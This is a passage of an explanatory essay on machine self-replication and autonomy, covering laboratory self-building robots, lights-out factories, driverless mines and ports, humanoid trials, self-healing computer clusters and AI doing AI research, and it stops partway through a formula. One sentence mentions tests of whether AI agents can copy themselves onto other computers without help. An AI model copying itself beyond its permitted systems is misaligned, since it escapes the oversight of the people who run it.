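Gregory Chirikjian's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tried to build robots from simpler parts than the Cornell cubes. Its early prototypes used Lego kits. One was a remote-controlled robot that assembled a copy of itself using fixtures in the work area. Another first built intermediate machines that helped with the copying. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a later robot that assembles six subsystems into a working replica of itself. People made the subsystems and set up a partly structured environment for the robot.

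The laboratory also built a robot with no computer control, which Eno, Mace and colleagues (2007) describe in *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control*. Leaving out the computer removes the part that would be hardest for a robot to make. But as the title indicates, the robot depends on a structured environment, so the people who prepare that environment do some of the work a computer would otherwise do.

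A group at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms that includes Neil Gershenfeld has built robots that crawl like inchworms over a structure of small, uniform lattice blocks, carrying new blocks to the edge and attaching them. The robots contain the same kind of block, so they can in principle assemble more robots as well as a larger structure. The group used simulations to plan large builds, including when to make more robots first. People still supply the blocks, including those that contain motors and electronics.

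### Random motion and living cells

Another approach is to let parts assemble through random collisions. Saul Griffith and colleagues built small tiles that float on an air table and collide at random, with onboard electronics controlling which collisions form bonds. A chain of tiles can act as a template for a second chain. Alattas and colleagues report that the tiles could select the right partners from a mixture and correct copying errors. *Toward Growing Robots* lists the largest size for this system as 30 modules. The tiles assembled without anyone steering them or setting them out in order, but the table kept them moving and each tile started with working electronics.

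In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported replicators made of frog cells. A clump of these cells swims around a dish by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, pushing loose stem cells into heaps. A large enough heap develops over several days into a new clump that can swim and make heaps of its own. Clumps in their natural round shape stop reproducing after a generation or two. Using a computer search, the researchers found a C shape that keeps reproducing for longer because it gathers loose cells like a snowplough.

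Nobody steers the clumps, and the loose cells don't need to be in any particular place. The clumps are therefore the most independent replicators described here, although the researchers supplied the living cells and the dish. Each cell is also far more complicated than a robot module. The parent clump only has to push cells together, because the cells can already grow the hairs that the new clump uses to swim.

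### The degree of self-replication

Chirikjian and his co-workers devised a measure for how much of the job a replicator does. They call it the degree of self-replication:

degree = complexity of the whole system / complexity of each part supplied to it

Complexity here could mean the number of components, the number of steps needed to assemble them, or the length of the program needed to make them. Chirikjian estimates that a bacterium might have a degree in the millions, because it builds itself from small molecules, while artificial replicators so far might have a degree in the tens or hundreds.

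For a robot made of *n* identical modules, the simplest calculation divides the total complexity of the modules by the complexity of one, which gives a degree of *n*. By this count the Cornell tower has a degree of 4 and the seal has a degree of 5, both below Chirikjian's range. One way to get a higher number is to count what the modules can do only in combination, as he suggests for gears that together make a working transmission.

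Suppose the seal assembled its modules too. Each module contains two frames, two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and ten magnets, or 16 components if we ignore the gears, screws and wires. Five modules would then have 80 components, so treating all components as equally complex gives a degree of 80. But when the parts differ widely, Chirikjian recommends dividing by the complexity of the most complicated one, which here is the microcontroller. If that has complexity *M* and everything else in the module adds up to *r*, then

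degree = 5 × (*M* + *r*) / *M* = 5 × (1 + *r*/*M*)

If the microcontroller is ten times as complicated as the rest of the module combined, the degree is 5.5. Assembling all the other components would be a real advance in robotics, but the measure would hardly change if the microcontroller were still supplied ready-made.

However, the measure may not reflect how complex the supplied parts are. Lee and Chirikjian's robot has six subsystems, so on a simple sum its degree can't be more than 6, whether those subsystems are sophisticated electronics or a few gears and switches. Simplifying the parts also simplifies the robot, so the ratio may not change. The measure can also overrate replicators with many identical parts. A clump of a thousand frog cells would score 1,000 if each cell counted as one part, although the parent only pushed the cells into a heap. So it makes sense to read the degree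 alongside a description of what people supplied.

Zykov and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on the information involved in copying. Self-replication is still a matter of degree under this measure, but the score is lower when the copy is imperfect, the surroundings have to be very specific, or the machine needs a lot of outside help. The feeding points at Cornell and the operator at Columbia would therefore lower those machines' scores, though neither affects the simple ratio.

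### Ready-made motors and chips

None of the machines in these experiments makes its own motors, sensors and chips from raw material. The frog cells come closest to making a motor, since they grow the hairs that move them, but they start as living cells that already contain the necessary machinery. RepRap makes brackets, but people have to buy its motors. The modules supplied to the assembling robots already contain motors and electronics. *Self-Concern Across Scales* states that self-replicating robots in general still use supplied resources and can't produce those materials "from the ground up".

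The Columbia bars depend on outside industry for their motors, microcontrollers and batteries, which are all commercial products. A tetrahedron can topple itself only if its bars stretch by more than 41.5% of their shortest length, and the group chose the longest-travel version of a commercial motor to reach 53%. Wyder and colleagues would like smaller, simpler modules, but the motors on the market limit how light and strong the bars can be. If the manufacturer stopped making that motor, the robots could still exchange their existing bars, but people would have to redesign the bar before making more.

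The laboratory robots are a long way from the later stages of the NASA plan, because building a motor takes wire, magnets and bearings, which magnetic blocks cannot make. Chirikjian would deliberately keep importing some vitamin parts, such as computers and lasers. He considers this easier, and also safer because the need for imports limits how far a system can copy itself.

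## How much of factories, mines and ports already runs without people?

Unlike the laboratory robot projects, FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of robot arms, has factories where robots help to make the motors for more robots. Some of its machine shops run through nights and weekends with nobody there. Many other plants run a few processes unattended, usually overnight, but people work at all of the best-documented sites. It is often hard to find out how many, because companies like to advertise how few they need.

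### Robots that make robots

A press report quoted in BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) describes a factory floor the size of a football field at FANUC's site near Mount Fuji, where "you might see four people". A trade journalist who toured the site with customers saw only one person, apparently carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, gives a total of 2,700 robots in 20 factories. The press report and the journalist's account both suggest that very few people work on the floor, but FANUC was showing customers what it sells, and neither account gives the number of staff who work off the floor.

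Manufacturing Dive repeats the common claim that a FANUC plant can run for about a month without much human input and build 50 robots a day. The month probably comes from a system that Kusuda (2008) describes in *Direct input and output system* as running unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. Kusuda attributes much of this to the equipment that stores and delivers materials, since even a perfect robot stops when it has nothing to work on. The 50 robots a day can't be the company's current total, because output had already reached about 8,000 a month, or roughly 270 a day, when FANUC made its 750,000th robot, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*.

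FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* says that machining can continue unmanned "for long hours, including nights and weekends", and that robots do all the work in the plant that makes motor amplifiers. But workers still assemble the heavy parts of moulding machines and wire-cutting machines, with help from collaborative robots, which can work next to people without a safety fence.

A machining plant that FANUC opened in 2018 shows more clearly how unattended running works. It has 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. The robots pick raw parts out of a jumbled bin, load them into the machine tools, and later remove the rough edges. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping to wait for help. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes checking screws and inspecting surfaces by eye as still hard to automate. The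 company also monitors the temperature partly to protect people from heatstroke, so it evidently expects people to be there.

FANUC opened its first robot-making plant in 1981 and ran it unattended for one or two shifts out of three. Freitas and Merkle report that the plant could not compete economically and closed, and that the company tried again in 1998. In 2000, FANUC started making metal cabinets for its controllers in a shop it intended to be fully automatic. Frequent small stoppages held the shop back, so the company changed the layout, added cameras, and replaced troublesome cables with wireless devices. The latest rebuild began operating in 2022, and FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives its aim as running for long hours with "minimal staff".

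FANUC casts and machines metal, moulds plastic, and makes motors and controllers, so its closure is far higher than that of any robot in the previous section. It still falls short of a factory that copies itself, because its list of factories doesn't include one for chips or bearings, and people decide what all of the factories make.

Most industrial robots work in plants that have far more people than robots. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that about 4.66 million were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, assuming that every robot lasts 12 years. Factories installed 542,000 that year, 54% of them in China. Even in South Korea, which had the world's highest density of robots in 2023, there were 1,012 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about ten employees per robot.

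### Shavers and phones

The Philips shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, usually appears next to FANUC in lists of dark factories. Manufacturing Dive calls it fully automated, with more than 120 robots and fewer than ten workers, who check quality. *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated "Dark Factories"*, an article by Gray, a company that designs and builds factories, gives the same figures.

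Markoff (2012), in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, visited the plant and found more people than the other accounts give. He reported 128 robot arms and "several dozen workers per shift", about a tenth as many workers as at a sister plant in China that assembled shavers by hand. The line ran in three shifts every day of the year, with people supervising from outside the robots' glass cages. The number of workers may have fallen since then, or the lower figure may cover only quality inspectors, but Markoff's is the only one of these accounts based on a visit.

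The whole site employs far more people, 1,700 according to NL Times' *Philips announce plans to cut 400 jobs at Drachten factory*. That total includes people who make other products, and Philips says the site also develops products. The planned job cuts follow a decision to move production of baby bottles and pacifiers to Indonesia and an outside supplier, so they aren't evidence of automation either.

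On the shaver line, one robot arm puts three bends in each of two wires and slips them into tiny holes, while others set thin spindles and miniature gears in place. The line manages this intricate work by keeping everything else the same. According to EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a page from a European association for manufacturing research, the order of the steps can't change and the parts can differ only slightly in shape. A sales director at Adept, which supplied the robots, told the trade magazine *Assembly* that switching products takes only a few minutes of teaching. Both accounts could be true if each new shaver model is very similar to the last.

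There is less evidence about Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing, and so far the claim that it is a dark factory rests only on what the company has said. When Lei Jun, the company's founder, presented the plant in July 2024, he said that it could make ten million phones a year, working around the clock, and that its key processes were fully automatic. Xiaomi also advertised a rate of one phone every six seconds. Ten million a year is about one every three seconds, so the six-second figure presumably describes a single production line. Neither figure shows how many people work in the plant or how long it runs without them, and Xiaomi decides which processes count as key.

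### Driverless trucks and remote cranes

An open-pit mine is much rougher than a shaver factory, but its owner controls every road and vehicle in it. Rio Tinto opened Gudai-Darri, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, in 2022 with driverless haul trucks and drills. The trucks use satellite positioning and a digital map to drive between the excavators and the dump point, and they stop when their sensors detect an obstacle. Controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

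Because the trucks have no drivers to relieve, they can work day and night, stopping for fuel and repairs. Driverless haulage still leaves a sizeable workforce to look after the machinery, prepare the blasting and operate excavators. Rio Tinto planned for about 600 permanent jobs at the mine, which it designed to produce 43 million tonnes of ore a year.

According to Rio Tinto's own figures, each of its driverless trucks in the region worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and loading and hauling cost about 15% less. The extra hours seem plausible, since 700 hours a year is a little under two hours a day, roughly the time that breaks and shift changes would take.

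The quay of a container terminal is harder to automate than the yard behind it, because the ships and their containers come from outside. In 2015 APM Terminals opened a terminal at Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam where driverless battery vehicles carry containers from the quay and automatic cranes can stack and rearrange them with nobody in the yard. Loading and unloading the ships still takes people. Operators in a control room handle the big quay cranes, and workers called lashers go on board to fasten and release the metal rods and locks that hold the containers in place.

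The independent evidence on automation is less favourable for ports than for mines. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed the industry in 2018 and found that automated ports had cut their operating costs by 15–35%, but their productivity had fallen by 7–15%. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, likewise concluded that automated ports were not generally more productive than conventional ones. The main attraction seems to be the lower wage bill, so ports with low wages have much less reason to automate.

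### Why some plants went back to people

Full automation is older than robots. In 1784 the American millwright Oliver Evans built a flour mill in Delaware where conveyors moved the grain between machines. One person poured in grain at the start and another filled sacks at the end. According to Assembly's *Man vs. Machine*, most lights-out (unstaffed) plants since then have made products that flow, such as chemicals and food. These are easier to automate because a machine can easily open a valve and cook or cool each batch for a set time.

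Automating the assembly of separate parts is harder to justify. Geoffrey Boothroyd, an engineer who specialised in designing products for assembly, told the magazine that a sophisticated assembly machine can take three years to develop and then has to run for at least three more to pay for itself. The product therefore has to sell in the millions and stay nearly the same for years. Shavers nearly meet those conditions, but many products don't.

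IBM's keyboard plant in Texas is the standard example of the trouble that product changes cause in automated factories. Freitas and Merkle described it in 2004 as completely lights-out. Drivers delivered materials to the door and collected finished keyboards, and a few engineers and technicians looked after the machines, but nobody touched the product. Accounts of the plant's history differ. Assembly calls it a short-lived project of the 1980s, while Gray has it still operating in 2003. They agree that it failed because the machinery could not cope with variations in the product. Assembly blames fixed tooling, meaning equipment made to hold or place particular parts.

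IBM also found that designing a product for robots to assemble can remove the need for robots. It designed its Proprinter, a computer printer, so that robots could assemble it easily, but the design was so simple that a person could put the printer together in three minutes. Boothroyd judged that robots had been the wrong choice.

Tesla made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wanted a highly automated line to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In the first three months of 2018 the company built fewer than 10,000, or about 750 a week. It removed a complicated network of conveyors that had never worked properly. A robot that was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing to pick up the fluffy material, and engineers then found that the cars didn't need the mats. Tesla set up another assembly line in a tent, with much more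 manual work, and reached 5,000 in the last week of June. Musk admitted that excessive automation had been his mistake.

Tesla kept the robots that weld car bodies, since stiff metal panels arrive in the same position every time. It cut back automation mostly in final assembly, where parts bend and workers have to reach inside the car. According to Manufacturing Dive, the company now reports 90% automation at its Nevada plant. There is no standard way to calculate such a percentage, and a plant could get very different results by counting tasks, working hours or machines.

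Some automation projects fail more from haste than from any flaw in automation itself. Stanley Black & Decker gave itself 18 months during the pandemic to automate a tool factory in Fort Worth, Texas, which it later closed. A critic quoted in Assembly's *Automation Is Not a One Size Fits All Proposition* thinks the system was rushed and not fully tested before installation. He also wonders whether the supplier, based in Eastern Europe, was too far away to fix problems quickly.

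Automated lines can also handle variety. The Los Angeles Times' *The New Competition* describes a $15 million line, built by the electrical manufacturer Allen-Bradley, that could make 720 versions of one device in batches as small as a single unit. A bar code on each plastic shell told the machines which version to make, and the machines checked it at 350 points and replaced faulty parts themselves. But Allen-Bradley's engineers had planned for all 720 versions, and the line could not have handled a product nobody had thought of when it was built in the same way.

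### The jobs left over

Even where machines make the whole product, people still prepare them, and some companies schedule production around this. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) describes a Japanese machine-tool factory, parts of which can run unmanned for up to 72 hours. Operators make small batches during the day and robots make medium-sized ones at night, so most changeovers, when someone has to set up a machine for a different part, happen while people are there.

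People also have to load and unload the machines. The US Postal Service has 365 driverless vehicles and 165 large robotic systems that move 300,000 trays of mail a day, but people still drive forklifts, move loaded pallets, and swap full containers for empty ones. Two of the jobs in Evans's flour mill therefore still exist more than 200 years later.

When an unattended machine breaks or jams, it needs a way to alert someone. Air Products, which makes industrial gases, took full-time operators out of many of its small plants. If a motor overheats or a valve sticks, the plant alerts an operator who may be at home, covering several sites. The operator tries to restart the process by computer and drives there if that doesn't work. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) contrasts this with a small machine shop where a die, the tool that bends the metal, broke during an unattended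 night. The machine had no alarm, and workers found parts all over the floor the next morning. The shop was using an expensive alloy, and a professor who visited said the accident wiped out its profit for the quarter.

Samuel Pierson, who ran a company that moulded plastic gears, did not want workers ready to intervene. He put his overnight machines in a separate building to stop people fiddling with them. He thought that workers find ways to keep a faulty process going when they should find out what is wrong with it. He preferred to find a stopped machine in the morning and work out why it had failed. This makes sense for cheap plastic gears, where a lost night costs little, but the machine shop with the expensive alloy could not have afforded to work this way.

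People also still judge quality, although machines have taken over much of this work. A machine can check every item for known defects more reliably than a tired inspector, but people are better at interpreting something unfamiliar, such as a mark that could be harmless or the first sign of a worn tool. Nieves (2026), in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, adds that people still have to work out the cause of defects and adjust the process for new products. Nieves runs a robotics company and might be expected to exaggerate what robots can do, so his scepticism carries some weight, although he would also have reason to reassure customers who worry about replacing their staff.

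Most of these jobs are labour, but deciding what counts as a defect is also part of directing the plant.

### Why the last few per cent cost the most

A company will normally automate the easiest and busiest jobs first, so what remains tends to be both harder and rarer. One consultant's example, which Markoff reports, shows why this matters. A robotic system costs $250,000 and replaces two operators who each earn $50,000 a year. It therefore saves $100,000 a year in wages, and

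payback time = cost / yearly saving = $250,000 / $100,000 = 2.5 years

The consultant estimated that the system would save a total of $3.5 million over 15 years. Wages account for only $1.5 million of that, so most of the estimated saving depends on the system being more productive than the operators.

Now suppose the company wants a robot to clear the jams, which take a $50,000-a-year worker half an hour of every eight-hour shift. If this robot also cost $250,000, it would save one-sixteenth of a salary, or $3,125 a year, and take 80 years to pay for itself. A robot that could do many such odd jobs would pay for itself much sooner, because it would spread its cost across all of them. But those jobs have little in common, and a person can already do them all.

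Longer unattended runs become harder in another way. Suppose that a group of *n* machines has to run for *T* hours, that each machine has a stoppage needing a person once every *M* hours on average, and that any such stoppage halts the whole group. If the stoppages are random and independent, the chance of getting through the run is

*P* = e^(−*nT*/*M*)

For a group of ten machines, about the size of one at FANUC's Tsukuba plant, to have a 90% chance of getting through a 60-hour weekend without a stoppage, each machine must run for about 5,700 hours between stoppages on average, or nearly eight months. For a 720-hour run, each would need to average about 68,000 hours, or almost eight years. Machines in a well-designed plant don't need to be quite so reliable, because the others can usually carry on when one stops. Making a camera try again was worthwhile for FANUC because, if a second attempt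 dealt with nine out of ten stoppages, the average time between stoppages would rise tenfold.

Automation also creates work. Manbir Sodhi, the professor who told the story of the broken die, warned that "getting the last person out of the process is very, very expensive". Assembly explains that companies often underestimate the labour needed for programming, maintenance and support. If a robot replaces the last assembler on a line but needs a technician for half of every shift, the company saves half a job at most, and the technician probably earns more than the assembler did. Steve Ward of IBM told The Wall Street Journal that his company had once imagined assembling printers without people, before it realised how much removing the last of them would cost. It benefited more from spending the money on making products easier to assemble.

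None of this sets a permanent limit on automation. In 1974 Pierson's machines could not make gears accurately for hours on end, but by 1993 he could buy machines that did. A robot salesman quoted by Assembly in the 2000s listed picking parts out of a bin among the main obstacles to lights-out assembly, but cheaper cameras and better software have since made it practical. The last few per cent of tasks that are expensive to automate keep changing, and a task can become practical to automate quite suddenly.

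### Humanoid robots on trial

Humanoid robots are an attempt to automate the odd jobs. A single machine that could walk wherever it was needed and use tools made for human hands might do enough of these jobs to pay for itself. But trials in 2025 and 2026 mostly tested whether a humanoid could do one repetitive job all day.

In the best-documented trial, robots made by the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure says that over about 11 months in 2025 the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, helping to build over 30,000 cars. BMW has since published the same totals, but neither company has had them independently audited.

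Those totals come to about 72 parts an hour. Figure's target was 84 seconds for a complete cycle of three parts, and at that speed 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours. The robots therefore spent somewhat more than 40% of their running time not working at full speed. Some of this may have been due to waiting for the line rather than to the robots themselves. The trial was also smaller than the publicity had suggested. Fortune reported in April 2025 that, according to BMW, a single robot was working on a single task, although Figure's chief executive had been talking about a fleet.

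Two Chinese companies have given figures that are easier to compare with human work. UBTech, which supplies humanoids to car and electronics factories, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its robots were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. In March, Xiaomi reported that a humanoid in its car factory had fitted nuts for three hours without help, keeping up with a 76-second cycle and placing the nuts correctly on both sides 90.2% of the time. At that rate, it would have failed about 14 times in the three hours, and each failure would need a second attempt or a person to correct it.

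Tesla has the most ambitious plans for humanoids, but Musk told investors in January 2026 that its Optimus robots were not yet doing any significant amount of useful work in its factories. These results will soon be out of date, since the robots run on AI models that are improving fast. But an ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor could already do most of the jobs in these trials, probably faster.

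Some manufacturers also want humanoids to build more humanoids. In February 2025 the American company Apptronik said that Jabil, a contract manufacturer, would make its Apollo robots and test them in its own plants. The plan was for the robots eventually to help build other Apollos. The following month, Figure announced that its robots would work on its own production line. Neither announcement gave output figures for robots doing this work. A two-armed FANUC robot without legs was already assembling smaller robots in 1998.

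## How far can computing systems run, repair and copy themselves?

If a server fails, software can start the same program on another server within minutes, without anyone touching the hardware, whereas a jammed part in an unattended factory usually stays jammed until someone arrives. Data centres therefore do more of their own maintenance than FANUC's factories, although someone still has to replace the failed server. Programs are also much easier to copy than robots, and researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers without help.

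### From autonomic computing to cluster managers

In October 2001 IBM warned in a manifesto that computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to look after. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. Kephart and Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003) describes systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. Each component would have a manager program that repeatedly monitors the component, analyses the readings, plans a response and carries it out. A thermostat runs a similar loop but needs no planning, because it can only switch the boiler on or off.

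Kephart and Chess illustrate their vision of self-managing computing with an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong results in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and the connections between modules to find the faulty one. It sends its findings to a human developer, who does the hardest part of the repair, fixing the bug.

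People would also keep setting the goals. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to magnify any mistake people made in setting a goal, since the system would act on the faulty goal in many places at once. Such mistakes would also be very hard to trace.

The same loop is now routine in cluster managers, programs that spread work across a group of servers. Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, is probably the best known. An operator declares the state they want, such as ten running copies of a web shop, and leaves the steps to the software. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a page of the software's documentation, uses the thermostat to explain this. The declared state corresponds to the temperature setting, and a program called a controller keeps comparing it with the actual state. If only eight copies are running,

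copies to start = wanted − actual = 10 − 8 = 2

Kubernetes has many small controllers, each handling one kind of task, partly because controllers can fail. A cluster may never reach a stable state, but this does no harm as long as the controllers keep working.

### One failed server

Suppose the power supply burns out in a server that was running two of the ten copies. With the default settings, Kubernetes handles it like this:

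1. The server stops sending its "heartbeat", a short signal that normally arrives every 10 seconds.
2. After 50 seconds of silence, a controller marks the server's condition as "unknown", as Kubernetes' *Node Status* explains. The cluster sends it no new work.
3. The controller waits another five minutes in case the server comes back, then removes the server's two copies from the list of running programs.
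4. Another controller now counts eight copies and starts two more on healthy servers. If the lost copies kept their data on a network disk, Kubernetes can attach it to the new ones.

The shop is back to ten copies after about six minutes, but the cluster has one server fewer. If the company rents virtual servers from a cloud provider, a controller can order another. *Controllers* points out that ordering one requires something outside the cluster. Repairing a physical server requires a technician with a new power supply.

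Kubernetes waits because a server stops responding whether it has died or its cable has been cut. It also limits how fast it moves work off unhealthy servers. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it normally clears at most one server every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the servers in one zone of a large cluster are unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds. If every server in every zone seems to be down, it treats this as a fault in its own connection and clears none. These limits give the loop a crude defence against bad readings, which an ordinary thermostat lacks. They also make automatic repair slowest in some of the largest failures. If 600 of a zone's 1,000 servers really died, moving their work at the reduced rate would take nearly 17 hours.

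### Faults that a restart can't cure

Kubernetes can restart a crashed program, but if a bug caused the crash, the program will probably crash again. According to the Kubernetes documentation, application errors have to be dealt with separately, and storage failures may need extra recovery steps.

A large AI training job is much harder to keep running than a web shop because thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, work in lockstep, and a single fault can stop them all. The usual defence is to save checkpoints of the job's progress at intervals and restart from the last one.

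Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes failures and recovery in unusual detail on a South Korean cluster with 504 GPUs in 63 servers. The training job needed 60 servers, leaving three spares. Operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days in 2025. Many GPU faults produce a numbered code that indicates the remedy. Some memory errors require only a program restart. A fault in the link between GPUs requires a GPU reset, and a GPU that loses its internal connection to the server entirely requires at least a server reboot.

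When training failed, Lablup's software could retry it automatically after about ten minutes. Four of its 12 series of retries restarted training, three of them on the first retry. Most of the others failed because the software or network fault was still there. In one series, 30 retries in a row failed.

Lablup, which makes the software, concludes that automatic recovery did 2.7 times better than manual restarts, but it compares this 33% success rate for whole series of automatic retries with a 12.5% rate for single manual attempts. The 12 series contained 73 attempts, so if each successful series restarted training once, only about 5% of automatic attempts worked. Automation was probably more useful because it was available at night and at weekends. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when retries succeeded and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job, and one manual recovery took 53 hours.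 That comparison includes only four automatic recoveries, and people may have been left with the harder faults.

Some of the remaining human jobs are mundane. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers couldn't rejoin the cluster. The software kept retrying for hours without the 60 servers it needed. The operators later switched to a licence that could move between machines.

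Components that slow down can be harder to deal with than components that fail completely. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, describes "gray failures", in which a part keeps working at reduced speed. In lockstep training, every other chip then has to wait for it. On the Korean cluster, operators found slow servers only by noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times someone excluded a server from a job.

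The cluster also had a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, not in tests with two to four. Five organisations had to pool their measurements to diagnose it. No part had failed, so a retry or a spare server could not fix the problem.

### How often large clusters fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78% of them. Only three times did the training run need significant manual intervention. These are Meta's own figures, and the company decided what counted as significant. They still show that software can keep a very large job going through hundreds of faults, as long as it has working machines to use.

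Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* turns Meta's count into a failure rate. Multiplying the GPUs by the hours and dividing by the 419 unexpected interruptions gives roughly one failure per 50,000 hours for each GPU, or one every six years or so. That sounds reliable, but consider 100,000 machines with the same rate:

failures per day = 100,000 × 24 / 50,000 = 48

*MCCL* reports that several AI companies are building training clusters of more than 100,000 chips. It cites an estimate that in a cluster that size, the first network link would fail within half an hour, even if links lasted five years on average.

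Now suppose that nobody repairs anything. If failures are random and the rate stays constant, the share of machines still working after *t* hours is

*S* = e^(−*t*/50,000)

This gives 84% after one year and 42% after five. These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because Meta counted interrupted jobs rather than broken machines. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in AI training, separates faults that stop a program from faults that put hardware out of use until it is reset, repaired or replaced. It cites 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and another study, on 256 GPUs, where it fixed 73%.

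Other evidence suggests the opposite. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which deals with failures when AI models are in use, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. The table shows what each of these figures would imply if every fault that a restart couldn't fix permanently disabled a machine.

| Assumption | Still working after 1 year | After 5 years |
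|---|---|---|
| One failure per 50,000 hours, all permanent | 84% | 42% |
| Same rate, but a restart cures 22.7% | 87% | 51% |
| Same rate, but a restart cures 73% | 95% | 79% |
| 2% of machines fail each month | 78% | 30% |
| 5% of machines fail each month | 54% | 5% |

The spread is so wide partly because operators count different things. A failed "machine" can be one GPU or a server with eight of them, and some would work again after a software reset. On the other hand, the formula ignores ageing and assumes that machines fail independently. In a real data centre, one broken cooling pump or network switch can disable many working machines, so an abandoned building would probably stop computing well before most of its chips had failed.

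### Spending the spares

A cluster manager deals with a dead machine by using a spare. The number of spares it needs is

spares = failures per day × days to replace a machine

At 48 failures a day, 48 spares are enough on average if replacements arrive within a day, but 336 are needed if they take a week. Epoch AI does a similar calculation for a million GPUs in 125,000 servers. If 20 servers fail every hour and each takes a day to replace, 480 spares would be enough, which is less than half a per cent of the cluster.

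Without replacements, 1,000 spares would last about three weeks. After that, a job that needed all 100,000 machines would stop at the next permanent failure. A more flexible workload could continue for years on fewer and fewer machines, but in neither case could the software replace the hardware it lost.

Frequent failures also cost time. If saving a checkpoint takes *c* hours, each machine fails once every *M* hours on average, and the cluster has *N* machines, the best interval between saves is

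*t* = √(2*cM*/*N*)

For the Llama 3 run, Epoch AI uses a save time of about 2.5 seconds, which gives an interval of about four minutes between saves and a loss of 2.1% of training time. With 100,000 machines and equally quick saves, the interval would fall to 95 seconds and the loss would rise to about 5%. But the formula leaves out the time needed to restart. On the Korean cluster, loading a checkpoint took 33 minutes on average. A cluster that failed every half hour and needed 33 minutes to reload would get almost nothing done.

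Epoch AI proposes keeping copies of the training state in the memory of other GPUs, so that a spare can take over quickly. It concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs. The arithmetic supports this as long as the supply of spares is replenished. Epoch AI allows several days for people to do this manually, but it doesn't consider what would happen if nobody restocked them.

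### Technicians and robots

*SIGMA* (2025) describes a computing cluster where software took over much of the routine work around repairs. The cluster ran large training jobs on about 1,700–2,100 AI chips between March and August 2025, while its operators automated more of the work of finding faults, isolating servers and testing them before they went back into service. The average time to return a server to use fell from 55.5 hours to 5, and the average time to recover an interrupted job fell from about two and a half hours to ten minutes. The operators report that the time to repair a server depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips.

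For decades, robot arms in data-centre tape libraries have fetched identical cartridges from numbered slots and put them into a reader. This works partly because each cartridge's position and orientation are always known, which means there is little disorder by Chirikjian's measure. Server repair is less predictable, since a failed server might have a burnt-out power supply, a leaking coolant pipe or a loose cable behind fifty others.

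Microsoft researchers have built prototype robots that handle and clean the optical connectors joining servers to the network. This seems a sensible place to start because the connectors are numerous and fairly standard, and dust on them is a common problem. But no operator appears to have published figures for robots carrying out all the repairs in a working data centre.

Designers can also try to make repair unnecessary. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it for two years. The company reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. It suspected that the container's dry nitrogen atmosphere had reduced corrosion and that the absence of people who might knock the equipment had helped. Pierson kept workers away from his overnight gear machines for a similar reason. The container still drew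 power through a cable from the shore, and Microsoft has not since built its data centres this way.

### How much of AI research AI does

Spare machines can keep an AI model running, but improving it takes research, and AI companies now report that their models do a growing part of that research. The best-known figures are all self-reported. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

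People supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The increase is large enough that it would remain even if some of the ratings were wrong. But nobody outside the company has verified the 26% figure, and a model might rate another model's contribution more generously than a researcher would.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to reach the much more demanding goal of an automated AI researcher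 by March 2028.

It's easy to overestimate how much these shares speed up research. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it instantly, while people need as long as before for everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a*)

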